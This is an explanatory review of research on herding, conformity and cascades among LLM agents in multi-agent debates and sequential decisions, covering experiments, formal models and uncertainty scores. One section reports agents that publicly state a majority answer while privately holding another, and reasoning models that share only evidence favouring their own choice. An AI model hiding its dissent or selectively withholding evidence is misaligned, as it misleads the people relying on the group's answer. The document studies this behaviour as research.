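With only three agents and four rounds, it is hard to tell whether an early error would eventually fade. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues studied far longer sequences in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), adapting the Music Lab experiment of 2006. In the original, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people sample and download unfamiliar songs in separate online markets, or "worlds". In some worlds, people could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict in those worlds.

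Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs and had 13 language models recommend them. Each agent received a persona with an age, a country and a taste in music. It saw the 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each model populated 17 worlds:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no recommendation counts
- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, who saw the counts beside titles in random order
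- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents each, who saw the titles sorted by count

Agents in a world acted one after another, and each recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw. A song's share of recommendations in the independent world was the measure of its intrinsic appeal to that model.

Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far song shares in the influence worlds departed from intrinsic appeal. The divergence is D = Σ p log(p/q), summed over all 48 songs, where p is a song's share in the influence world and q is its share in the independent one. It is zero if the shares are identical. All 13 models diverged significantly in both conditions. Their average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while the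 small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

The worlds also diverged from each other under strong influence. A song's share differed by 2.4 percentage points between two worlds of the same model, averaged over songs and models, which is more than the average song's entire share of 2.1% (one in 48). Between random halves of the independent world, the difference was only 0.3 points. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average, while the other models were more than twice as unpredictable.

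The first 30 agents in each world strongly influenced what followed, although they were only 4% of the population. The table gives correlations between the songs' shares in the influence worlds and two possible predictors.

| Population | Intrinsic appeal: weak influence | Intrinsic appeal: strong influence | First 30 choosers: weak influence | First 30 choosers: strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
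| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Later choices would correlate somewhat with those of the first 30 agents even without influence, because early and late agents would like many of the same songs. But without influence, the first 30 agents should predict later choices less well than 1,440 independent agents do, because 30 is a much smaller sample. The first 30 were the better predictor in 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and in all 13 under strong influence. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, where later choices had a correlation of 0.998 with the first 30 agents' choices and 0.118 with intrinsic appeal.

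Hashemi and colleagues tested whether the worlds corrected themselves by splitting each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and comparing the song ranking in each half with the songs' intrinsic appeal. Among people, the later half matched better in 15 of 16 worlds, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The researchers note that longer sequences might still have corrected themselves.

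The comparison with people is rough because people in the Music Lab heard recordings of different songs, sampled as many as they liked and downloaded their favourites, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark.

A bigger difference from debate is that the agents saw only counts, without arguments. An agent that dissents in a debate can explain why and persuade others, but a single vote against a popular song hardly changes its count. The lock-in may also have come more from agents' limited attention than from agents ignoring their own opinions. Agents could recommend a song only after picking its title, so few of them read the unpopular songs, which had little chance to catch up. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent read 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence under strong influence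 fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Debaters all consider the same question, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

### Do more capable models herd less?

Hashemi and colleagues found less herding among more capable models. They ranked the 13 models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. Scores ranged from 1 for Gemma 3 4B to 48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rank correlation between this score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The correlation with unpredictability relative to the independent world was about −0.7 in both conditions. The reasoning models mostly had the higher scores, so with 13 models it is hard to tell whether general capability or reasoning before answering reduces herding.

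*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a position paper by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (May 2026), argues the reverse, that larger models are more likely to adopt the first agent's decision. In its experiment, four copies of one model, acting as consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager, judged 5,760 invented credit applications. Each agent read the application, all earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, and the last agent made the final decision. With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors.

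High agreement alone is weak evidence of copying, because instances of a good model may well agree without reading each other's answers. The effect of speaking order is more informative. Bajaj and colleagues ran the same applications through all 24 orders of the four roles for the two Llama models. Depending on the order, the smaller model approved between 36.4% and 95.4% of applications, a range of 59 points. Llama 3.1 70B approved between 71.5% and 93.2%, a range of 21.7 points. Qwen 2.5 72B had a range of about 21 points over eight orders. Order mattered much less for the larger models, although Bajaj and colleagues write that sensitivity to order "persists or grows" with scale.

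The larger models did herd to some extent. Llama 3.1 70B must have approved at least 21.7% of applications in one order and refused them in another. Since its agents almost never disagreed within a chain, some of them must have judged the same application differently depending on what they had read.

| | Hashemi and colleagues | Bajaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recommend songs, with no right answer | Approve or refuse credit, with a fixed scoring rule |
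| What agents see | Counts of earlier recommendations | Earlier verdicts and the reasons for them |
| Models | 13, ranked by benchmark score | 3, compared by size |
| Main measure | Distance from independent choices | Agreement and error correction within a chain |
| Effect of changing only the history | Smaller for more capable models | Smaller for larger models |

The two experiments come closest to measuring the same thing in the last row, and there their results agree. The conflict comes from treating agreement between agents as a sign of lock-in, when agreement should also rise as models get better at finding the same answer independently. The near-absence of error correction is more worrying, but hard to interpret without knowing what each agent would have decided alone. Model size is also only a rough proxy for capability. The two large models in the credit experiment date from 2024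 and are not reasoning models.

Other evidence contradicts the idea that small models are more independent. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a wrong answer that seven peers had supposedly all given. Llama 3.2 3B, the small model in the credit experiment, switched to the wrong answer 40.8% of the time, while none of the other 11 did so more than 16.9% of the time. Telling the models to reason before answering cut the average switching rate from 13.3% to 6.7%, and models conformed less on tasks they were better at.

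Capability seems to matter less when there is no answer to work out. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested models on social scenarios, such as ones at work or in education, and found no relation between conformity and capability. GPT-4o mini, the least capable model, conformed 64% of the time, compared with 79% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92% for Llama 3.3 70B.

An older result even suggests that more capable models follow majorities more readily. De Marzo, Castellano and García (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, modelled the chance that an agent adopts an opinion as ½[tanh(βm) + 1], where m is that opinion's lead among the agent's peers. β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and a group can reach consensus only if β is above 1. As groups grow, β falls, dropping below 1 at about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B but only beyond about 1,000 for more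 capable models. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers a less worrying explanation. Models in its experiments followed a clear majority in groups of any size, but had trouble recognising a narrow one in a large group. More capable models may therefore just be better at recognising which side is ahead.

Most of these results are consistent with capability reducing herding mainly by strengthening the private signal. A more capable model is more confident in its algebra and has less reason to defer, but it gains no such advantage on questions of taste or social convention. Even a more capable model may defer when the alternative is plausible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested conformed, mostly to answers close to the model's own. Doubling the number of other participants from five to ten often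 made no significant difference.

### Do later agents ignore their own signals?

A cascade would produce order effects, but they do not prove that agents ignore their own signals. Order would also affect the outcome if agents merely gave earlier answers too much weight, but then an agent with strong enough reasons would still dissent. To demonstrate a cascade, an experimenter would have to hold the earlier answers fixed, change an agent's private signal and find that its answer stays the same.

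Neither the first-speaker experiment nor the Music Lab experiment does this. Xu and colleagues know what each model answers alone, but they measure influence by comparing that answer with the outcome of the whole debate. A strong agent that defers at its first turn and later persuades the others therefore counts the same as one that never deferred. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, the agents never read most of the songs, so they have no considered opinion of them to ignore.

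*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) comes closer, because it gives the models their private signals explicitly. In its medical scenario, the model learns of one symptom that indicates the right diagnosis two times in three, then reads the diagnoses of one to three equally reliable colleagues. The signals are right 55% of the time in a legal scenario and 70% of the time in an investment scenario. The researchers used the answers of nine models to estimate how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the correct weight.

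| Scenario | Reliability of each signal | Weight on own signal | Weight on each colleague | Kept own signal when one colleague disagreed (evidence even) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

With the weakest signals, the models gave one colleague almost twice as much weight as their own evidence, so even the second agent in a sequence would tend to copy the first. In the other two scenarios, the models gave every source too little weight. But in all three scenarios, two matching colleagues outweighed one contrary signal, so the third agent would tend to follow them, as in the 1992 model. Following them is not a mistake here, because the prompts describe each colleague as a separate source of known reliability. The experiment does not show whether a model would detect that a colleague had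 merely copied someone else, which is when cascades cause harm.

Other evidence suggests that models keep following their own signals longer than the theory predicts. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), agents decided whether to buy a car after seeing earlier buyers' choices and a private message of known reliability. They overreacted to messages that contradicted their prior belief and underreacted to messages that agreed with it. They therefore disregarded a private message only when the public belief was stronger than the 1992 model requires.

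Early influence can also fade within a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) put a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent through all six speaking orders. In debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence, the opening statements and first rounds leaned towards whichever partisan spoke first. By the concluding remarks, attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. These agents were instructed to represent a point of view, and that instruction stayed in place whatever the other speakers said. An agent answering a multiple-choice question has no such instruction, only its own reasoning, and if it defers at its first turn, as Flash did on the question about the key, that reasoning may never enter the transcript.

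## The case that debating agents converge for other reasons

The agents in the 1992 model speak once, see what others chose but not why, have independent signals, and copy others only when doing so is more likely to be right. Debating agents, by contrast, speak repeatedly and explain their answers. They are often copies of one model that make the same mistakes, and they may repeat an answer just because it appears in the prompt. Any of these differences could lead them to agree without a cascade.

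### Agents that add up answers

Perhaps each agent just keeps a running tally of the answers it reads. Choi and colleagues built a model of simultaneous debate on this idea. Each agent has a positive number for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. It replies at random, giving each answer with a probability equal to its belief in it. After every round, it adds 1 to an answer's number for each agent that gave that answer, itself included. (Before replying, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these numbers as parameters, which doesn't change how often it gives each answer. The full name is the Dirichlet-compound-multinomial model.)

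Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so their belief in the right answer is 60%. After they read the opening answers, their belief depends on how many of the five were right.

| Right answers out of five | Probability | New numbers | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 8 and 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 7 and 3 | 70% |
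| 3 | 34.6% | 6 and 4 | 60% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 5 and 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 4 and 6 | 40% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 3 and 7 | 30% |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60%, and it stays 60% in every later round. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. Choi and colleagues prove that belief in the correct answer is a martingale if each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition.

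Debate therefore does not improve the average agent's accuracy, and it makes the majority vote slightly less accurate. In the example, the vote's accuracy falls from 68.3% before the debate to 66.7% after one round, because the agents' beliefs move together and their errors cancel out less often. This fits the result that five copies of Qwen2.5-7B did better by voting than by debating.

Choi and colleagues left sequential debate to future work, but the same update gives a martingale there too. If the second speaker starts with the same 3 and 2, its belief becomes 4/6 (67%) when the first speaker is right and 3/6 (50%) when the first is wrong. The average is again 60%.

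Public belief in the 1992 model is also a martingale, so the martingale result doesn't count against cascades. With p = 0.7, suppose agent 1 has answered B, so that public belief in B is 70%. Agent 2 then answers B with probability 79%, which raises public belief to 75.3%, or D with probability 21%, which returns it to 50%. The average is still 0.79 × 75.3% + 0.21 × 50% = 70%. After a cascade starts, public belief stays constant, which also fits a martingale. Any belief that follows Bayes' rule is a martingale, because an observer who expected new evidence to raise their confidence on average should already be more confident.

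Flat accuracy cannot rule out copying either. If every agent copied the first speaker, average accuracy would be the same at every turn. In the 1992 model, average accuracy rises from 70% for agent 1 to 75.3% in the long run, but a rise that small is easy to miss. Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of their agents as essentially flat over five rounds. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did stay at 80% on professional medicine, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic.

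A more basic problem is that the tally produces very little convergence. In the example, any two agents agree 52% of the time at first, and this rises to only about 58% however long they debate. Weaker starting beliefs would give the early answers more influence, but could not raise agreement above about 66%. Real debates often end in near-unanimity, so agents must favour the leading answer by more than its share of the tally.

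Later papers include factors that the tally leaves out. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights each answer by the speaker's confidence, and belief in the right answer rises on average if confidence tracks correctness. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each agent also forms a private critique of what it has read, and beliefs improve if these critiques tend to favour the right answer. Both results require agents to have some way to tell good answers from bad ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) points out that debate can make the agents' answers more correlated even without this.

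### Agents that change their minds unprompted

An agent that switches to a peer's answer may not have been following the peer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with five copies of GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. All five first answered alone. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing its peers' answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

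| What the agent did | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed without seeing peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's on seeing the answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only on seeing the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Changed in some other pattern | 143 | – | – | – |
| Never changed | 1,687 | – | – | – |

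Agents changed 37% of their answers when they saw no peers' answers and 47% when they did, so a study without the first condition would have attributed many spontaneous changes to social influence. Of the answers that agents kept when alone, 29.3% changed after the agents saw their peers' answers, and Hao and colleagues reserve the term "strict conformity" for these changes. Even some of these may be chance, since an agent that kept its answer in one run might have changed it in another.

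The rate of spontaneous change depends heavily on the model and the prompt. It was 12% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark. On GPQA questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider.

The agents were also somewhat selective about which peers they followed. Hao and colleagues compared agents that started with the right answer to agents that started with a wrong one but had at least one correct peer, adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's own answer. After seeing only the answers, 33% of the wrong agents switched to the right answer, while 24% of the right agents switched to a wrong one. The two rates should have been about equal if the agents had ignored their private signals. This is evidence against a complete cascade, and it means some of the deference was justified.

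Of the agents that started with a wrong answer and were stable when answering alone, 49% had no correct peer to follow. When Hao and colleagues fabricated the answers of four peers, accuracy rose from 6% with no correct peer to 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. The agents' selectivity therefore made little difference against a clear majority.

Full debate made the group no more accurate overall than having each agent reconsider alone. The majority was right on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions in the sample in both cases. Debate gave the right majority answer on 107 questions where reconsidering alone did not, and the reverse happened on another 107. Debate also used 57% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

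### Deference and confidence

A rational agent should switch to a peer's answer more readily when it is unsure of its own. Suppose hearing a peer's answer is strong enough evidence to double the odds that the answer is correct. An agent that initially gave its own answer a 50% probability and the peer's 40% should switch, but one that gave them 90% and 5% should not.

*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) found that GPT-4o mini switched to a peer's answer most often when it had little confidence in its own answer and gave the peer's a high probability. The study measured the probability the model gave to each option, then presented one of the options as another agent's answer. Over six benchmarks, the model switched 48% of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice and 29% of the time when the peer gave the option the model rated least likely. *Conformity in Large Language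 Models* (2024) had already reported that models conform more on questions where they start out less confident.

The 1992 model itself involves a confidence gap, so finding one is not by itself evidence against a cascade. But if some agents would still be confident enough to dissent, the group is herding without a cascade.

Some of the switching was irrational. Second choices are often wrong, and following them lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o mini also switched more often when the prompt listed disagreeing peers before agreeing ones, although the information was the same.

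How Cho and colleagues presented the peers' answers mattered too. When the prompt gave the percentage of peers behind each answer, switching on factual questions had a correlation of −0.37 with how far the peers who agreed with the model outnumbered those who disagreed. When the prompt gave each peer's answer and reasons separately, the correlation was only −0.07, though the model switched more often overall. Cascades in the 1992 model depend on who chose what, but the number of peers on each side may hardly matter once agents read their reasons.

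### What the reasoning adds

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the effect of reading other agents' reasoning. It ran simultaneous debates on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. Each debate used three copies of one model, which was Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B. In a control condition called reflection, the agents answered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's replies. The difference between the two conditions therefore measures the effect of reading those replies, separate from the effect of having more time to think.

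For each changed answer, Batra and colleagues returned to the point where the agent had read its prompt but not yet written anything. They forced it to answer immediately and compared that answer with the one it had eventually given.

| Changed answers already fixed before the agent wrote any reasoning | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

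A debating agent that changes its answer before writing anything may have copied the other agents and made up its reasons afterwards, but an agent that had read a sound proof would also change its answer at that point. In reflection, the prompt contains no new argument, so a change has to come mostly from what the agent itself writes. The gap between debate and reflection shows that the other agents' messages caused many of the changes, but not whether the agents weighed those messages or merely copied them.

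The result does weaken one reason to expect debate to avoid cascades, namely that agents' explanations could reveal their private signals. An agent that has already adopted a peer's answer will justify that answer instead of revealing its own signal, and the next agent to read the justification may mistake it for independent support.

Batra and colleagues also showed agents only parts of their peers' messages and measured how much the odds shifted towards the peers' answer. For Qwen, seeing only the answers multiplied the odds by about 1.8, and seeing the reasoning without its final line multiplied them by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence for Qwen and 60% for Gemma. These figures may overstate the role of argument, because reasoning usually makes clear which answer it supports even without the last line.

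Agents can find bad reasons persuasive. Hao and colleagues gave three models a wrong answer from one peer, in cases they had chosen because GPT-4o was prone to switch its answer.

| How the peer presented the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek V4 Flash adopted it | Qwen3-Plus adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| Claim that it was correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| General text that solved nothing | 78% | 12% | 36% |
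| Plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87% | 37% | 54% |

Specific wrong reasoning was most persuasive for every model. Empty text was more persuasive than a plain claim only for GPT-4o, and it was less persuasive for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so models differ in how closely they examine the text they are given.

Agents do take some account of who is speaking. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, a peer's stated track record had more influence than its professional status in all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Agents also gave more weight to a message if the prompt presented it as their own earlier answer, which multiplied the odds in its favour by 2.1 to 3.7. This preference should make debating agents harder to draw into a cascade once they have committed to an answer, though a later speaker in a sequential debate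 has not yet committed to one at its first turn.

Some copying may involve no judgement about other agents. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that a wrong answer inserted into the prompt without a source changed a model's answer 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% when the wrong answer came from one named speaker. The figure was 74.7% with six repetitions and 62.7% with six different speakers. In the 1992 model, an earlier answer matters only because someone with a private signal chose it, and text without a speaker carries no such signal. A language model might still take the text as a hint from whoever wrote the question. Models that switched gave their new wrong answer an average probability of 92%.

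### What three agreeing agents are worth

Debate increased agreement much more than it increased accuracy in Batra and colleagues' experiments. The table shows accuracy and how often the agents all agreed on a wrong answer after three rounds. It also shows how often they all agreed after twelve rounds on questions where they had disagreed at the start.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
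| Majority accuracy, debate minus opening vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Unanimous after twelve rounds of debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Unanimous after twelve rounds of reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

Llama's gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. Llama also had the largest increase in unanimous wrong answers, from 11.8% of questions under reflection to 19.2% under debate. Debate did not make more majorities wrong than reflection did, so the additional unanimous errors came mainly from groups that would have had a wrong majority and at least one dissenter under reflection.

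Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters, n = 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between agents in whether they are right. Three agents count as three voters if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). After twelve rounds on questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters under debate and 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection.

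This measure cannot distinguish copying from persuasion. Any group that always ends in unanimity scores 1, even if one member has found a proof and convinced the others. The small gain in accuracy is more informative, since agents who were pooling good arguments should have improved on their opening vote by more than about a point.

Shared errors explain much of the agreement. Over all questions with a correct answer, three copies of a model were equivalent to only 1.27 to 1.62 independent voters after three rounds of reflection, although none had read another's reply. Debate lowered this to 1.07 for all three models. Most of the fall from three voters to one therefore happened without communication. Part of that fall is harmless, because copies of a model also get the same easy questions right.

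Debate made agents more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong majority answer. When the opening majority was wrong, Qwen's agents ended up unanimous on that answer 76% of the time with debate and 54% without it. For Llama, the figures were 76% and 43%. But among groups that started with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, between 17% and 27% settled on an answer other than the majority's, which would not happen if agents simply followed the larger side.

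### Agents that hide their disagreement

Agents may also agree in public while privately holding to a different answer. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model what happens when they do. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and either can be right or wrong. An agent that agrees with the majority of the statements it sees says so. Otherwise it does one of two things:

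- With probability c it withholds its dissent and states the majority answer. It then comes to believe that answer with probability a.
- With probability 1 − c it states its own belief. It may then reconsider, with a probability of s times the share of statements that disagree with it, and if it does, it reaches the right answer with probability h.

The same reconsideration rule applies to agents who agree with the majority but see some dissent. Suppose only a few agents privately hold the right answer and the rest are wrong. The group can recover only if this minority grows, and each of its members faces a wrong majority.

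- If the member withholds (probability c), it still has the right belief with probability 1 − a.
- If it speaks (probability 1 − c), it sees nothing but disagreement, so it ends up wrong with probability s(1 − h).
- If it speaks, its statement also leads wrong agents to reconsider, which wins over an average of s × h of them.

Each correct agent is therefore replaced by

c(1 − a) + (1 − c)[1 − s(1 − h) + sh] = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

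correct agents, where γ = s(2h − 1) is the net rate at which open disagreement corrects beliefs. The minority grows if this is more than 1, which requires (1 − c)γ > ca. The critical withholding rate is therefore

c* = γ/(γ + a).

For example, if a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, then c* = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. A group whose members withhold 40% of their dissent can recover, because the multiplier is 1 − 0.20 + 0.36 = 1.16. If they withhold 70%, the multiplier is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83, and the correct minority dies out. If agents never came to believe what they said (a = 0), c* would be 1, and the group could recover at any withholding rate below 100%.

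Mansuri and colleagues tested the threshold on a task in which five agents had to choose the stronger of two job candidates. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, and the agents' private notes held the evidence for the stronger one. Between none and three of the agents, depending on the task, had enough evidence to choose correctly alone. In each of three rounds, every agent made a public recommendation and could share one note. In a separate call, the researchers asked for an answer that no other agent would see.

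As the model predicts, the benefit of discussion over voting shrank the further the withholding rate rose above a group's critical value. The same relation held on medical diagnoses and on HiddenBench, another test that splits evidence between agents. It did not clearly hold on questions that require combining several documents. The model also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. Groups often recovered because an agent shared decisive evidence, which the equations leave out.

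Discussion was more useful in six models that normally reason before answering when the researchers turned reasoning off or, in one case, down to its lowest setting. The agents were then generally less likely to adopt the majority answer privately, and they corrected more errors, but withholding did not change consistently. Reasoning models also tended to share evidence for their own choice and keep back evidence against it.

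Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning reduces conformity, which seems to conflict with this. But their models faced questions that a single agent could answer, where careful thought helps it resist a wrong majority. In the hiring task, most agents had misleading evidence, and the better they reasoned from it, the more firmly they supported the wrong candidate.

Mansuri and colleagues also directly controlled whether agents withheld dissent, using four models. Replacing every public answer with the majority answer almost eliminated the benefit of discussion. Replacing public answers with private ones increased the benefit only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models' public answers already matched their private ones, so there was no hidden dissent.

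"Withholding" is a misleading name for many of the cases it covers. It includes every case in which an agent states the majority answer after privately favouring another one in the previous round, even if the agent has since changed its mind. In the reasoning models, both the shared evidence and the agent's new private answer usually favoured the majority answer. An agent in a cascade would look the same, because it would also state the majority answer and believe it.

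### Telling these explanations from a cascade

Agents may converge for several of these reasons at once, but each explanation predicts something that a pure cascade does not.

| Explanation | Observation that would set it apart from a cascade |
|---|---|
| Agents tally answers | Every further copy of an answer makes it harder for new evidence to change their minds. In a cascade, only the first few answers do this. |
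| Copies share errors | Agents give the same wrong answer without reading one another. |
| Agents follow reasons | Agents stop switching if they see the same earlier answers without the reasons, or with reasons that don't support them. |
| Unsure agents defer | An agent given a stronger private signal dissents, although the earlier answers are the same. |
| Agents repeat what is in the prompt | An answer has as much influence when the agent knows that nobody with information chose it. |
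| Agents hide dissent | After reading the earlier answers, an agent privately gives a different answer from the one it states. In a cascade, both answers match the group's. |

Existing evidence counts against the idea that agents simply tally their peers' answers. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, ten peers often swayed models no more than five did, and sometimes less. Shared errors cannot fully explain convergence either, because Xu and colleagues got different results from the same agents and questions by changing who spoke first. Tallying, persuasion and hidden dissent could all produce that first-speaker effect, since the other agents read the first answer before giving their own.

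The experiments of Hao, Batra, Mansuri and their colleagues all began with a round in which the agents answered independently, and a harmful cascade is least likely in debates that start this way. The results show that agents have other reasons to converge, but not how much those reasons contribute to convergence when the agents speak one at a time.

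## The case that output uncertainty reveals a failing debate

People who rely on a debate may not need to know why its agents converged, as long as a score warns them when the answer is probably wrong. In *The Value of Variance*, Tang and colleagues argue that failing debates show warning signs. They compare a struggling AI system to a confused person who hesitates and contradicts themselves. They expect the agents in a failing debate to keep changing their answers, disagree with one another and end up divided. Other scores from 2026 use different signs, such as the probability a model assigned to its own words.

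### Three levels of uncertainty

Tang and colleagues compute three scores for each question, counting the independent opening answers as round 0.

- **Intra-agent uncertainty** measures how often agents change their minds. It is a weighted average of the flip rate (how often an agent's answer differs from its answer in the round before) and the revision rate (the share of agents whose last answer differs from their first).
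- **Inter-agent uncertainty** is the share of pairs of agents that disagree, averaged over all rounds, including round 0.
- **System-level uncertainty** is (H + D + L)/3. H is the normalised entropy of the agents' answers. D is 1 if any agent disagrees with the others at the end and 0 if all agree. L, the leave-one-out instability, is the share of agents whose removal would change the result of the final vote.

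Suppose five agents debate a question with four options for five rounds. They open 3–2 for B over D. In round 1, one of the D agents switches to B, and no agent changes its answer again. One agent in five has revised its answer, so the revision rate is 0.2. Of the ten pairs of agents, six disagree in round 0 and four in each later round, so inter-agent uncertainty is (0.6 + 5 × 0.4)/6 = 0.43. The final vote is 4–1, which gives a system-level score of 0.45.

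The flip rate in this example is 0, although one agent did flip, because the formula leaves out the step from round 0 to round 1, in which the agents first read each other's answers. This may be a mistake, since the version that Tang and colleagues use for training includes that step. Taken literally, the formula gives a flip rate of 0 to any agent that copies its peers in that step and then keeps its answer, and only the revision rate counts the change.

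The paper also defines the entropy inconsistently. In the overview, H covers the answers from all rounds, but in the formal definition and the training reward it covers only those from the final round. The difference is small in a debate that converges early. If the agents split 3–2 in the first round and are unanimous in the next five, the final-round entropy is 0 and the entropy over all 30 answers is 0.18. The corresponding system-level scores would be 0 and 0.06.

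With the formal definition, a question with four options and five agents gives these scores.

| Final vote | Entropy (H) | Disagreement (D) | Leave-one-out (L) | System-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 3–2 | 0.49 | 1 | 0 or 0.6 | 0.50 or 0.70 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.72 |

(Removing one of the three majority voters from a 3–2 vote leaves a tie, so L depends on how the software breaks ties.)

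All three components come from the same vote count, so they overlap heavily. The score increases most when the vote goes from unanimous to a single dissenter. D alone then contributes 1/3, and no debate can score between 0 and 1/3. In practice, the system-level score mostly measures whether the agents ended up unanimous.

### How well the scores separate failures from successes

Tang and colleagues ran debates with five agents and five rounds on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and CommonsenseQA. Each agent was a different small to medium-sized model, such as Qwen-3-8B or Phi-4, and a majority vote decided the answer. Debates that were already wrong in round 0 also count as failures.

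All three scores were higher on average for failures than for successes on every benchmark. On GSM8K, for example, the system-level score averaged 0.67 for failures and 0.09 for successes. The table gives the correlation between each score and accuracy in debates among Qwen agents.

| | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-agent | −0.70 | −0.66 | −0.62 |
| Inter-agent | −0.68 | −0.71 | −0.65 |
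| System-level | −0.82 | −0.79 | −0.76 |

These correlations are strong. A debate with any dissent scores at least 1/3, so an average of 0.09 means at most 27% of the successful debates ended with dissent. No five-agent debate can score above about 0.87, so an average of 0.67 means at least 77% of the failed debates ended with dissent. The score works well here because most successes were unanimous and most failures were not. At most 23% of the failures ended with all agents agreeing on a wrong answer, which scores 0. A debate would also score 0 after a complete cascade.

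Much of the correlation probably reflects how hard the questions were. Hard questions cause both errors and disagreement, even among agents that never communicate, and inter-agent uncertainty includes the disagreement in round 0. The most informative comparison would be with the spread of the opening answers alone, which takes only one round to measure. Tang and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their results do not show how much measuring uncertainty in later rounds improves the prediction of errors.

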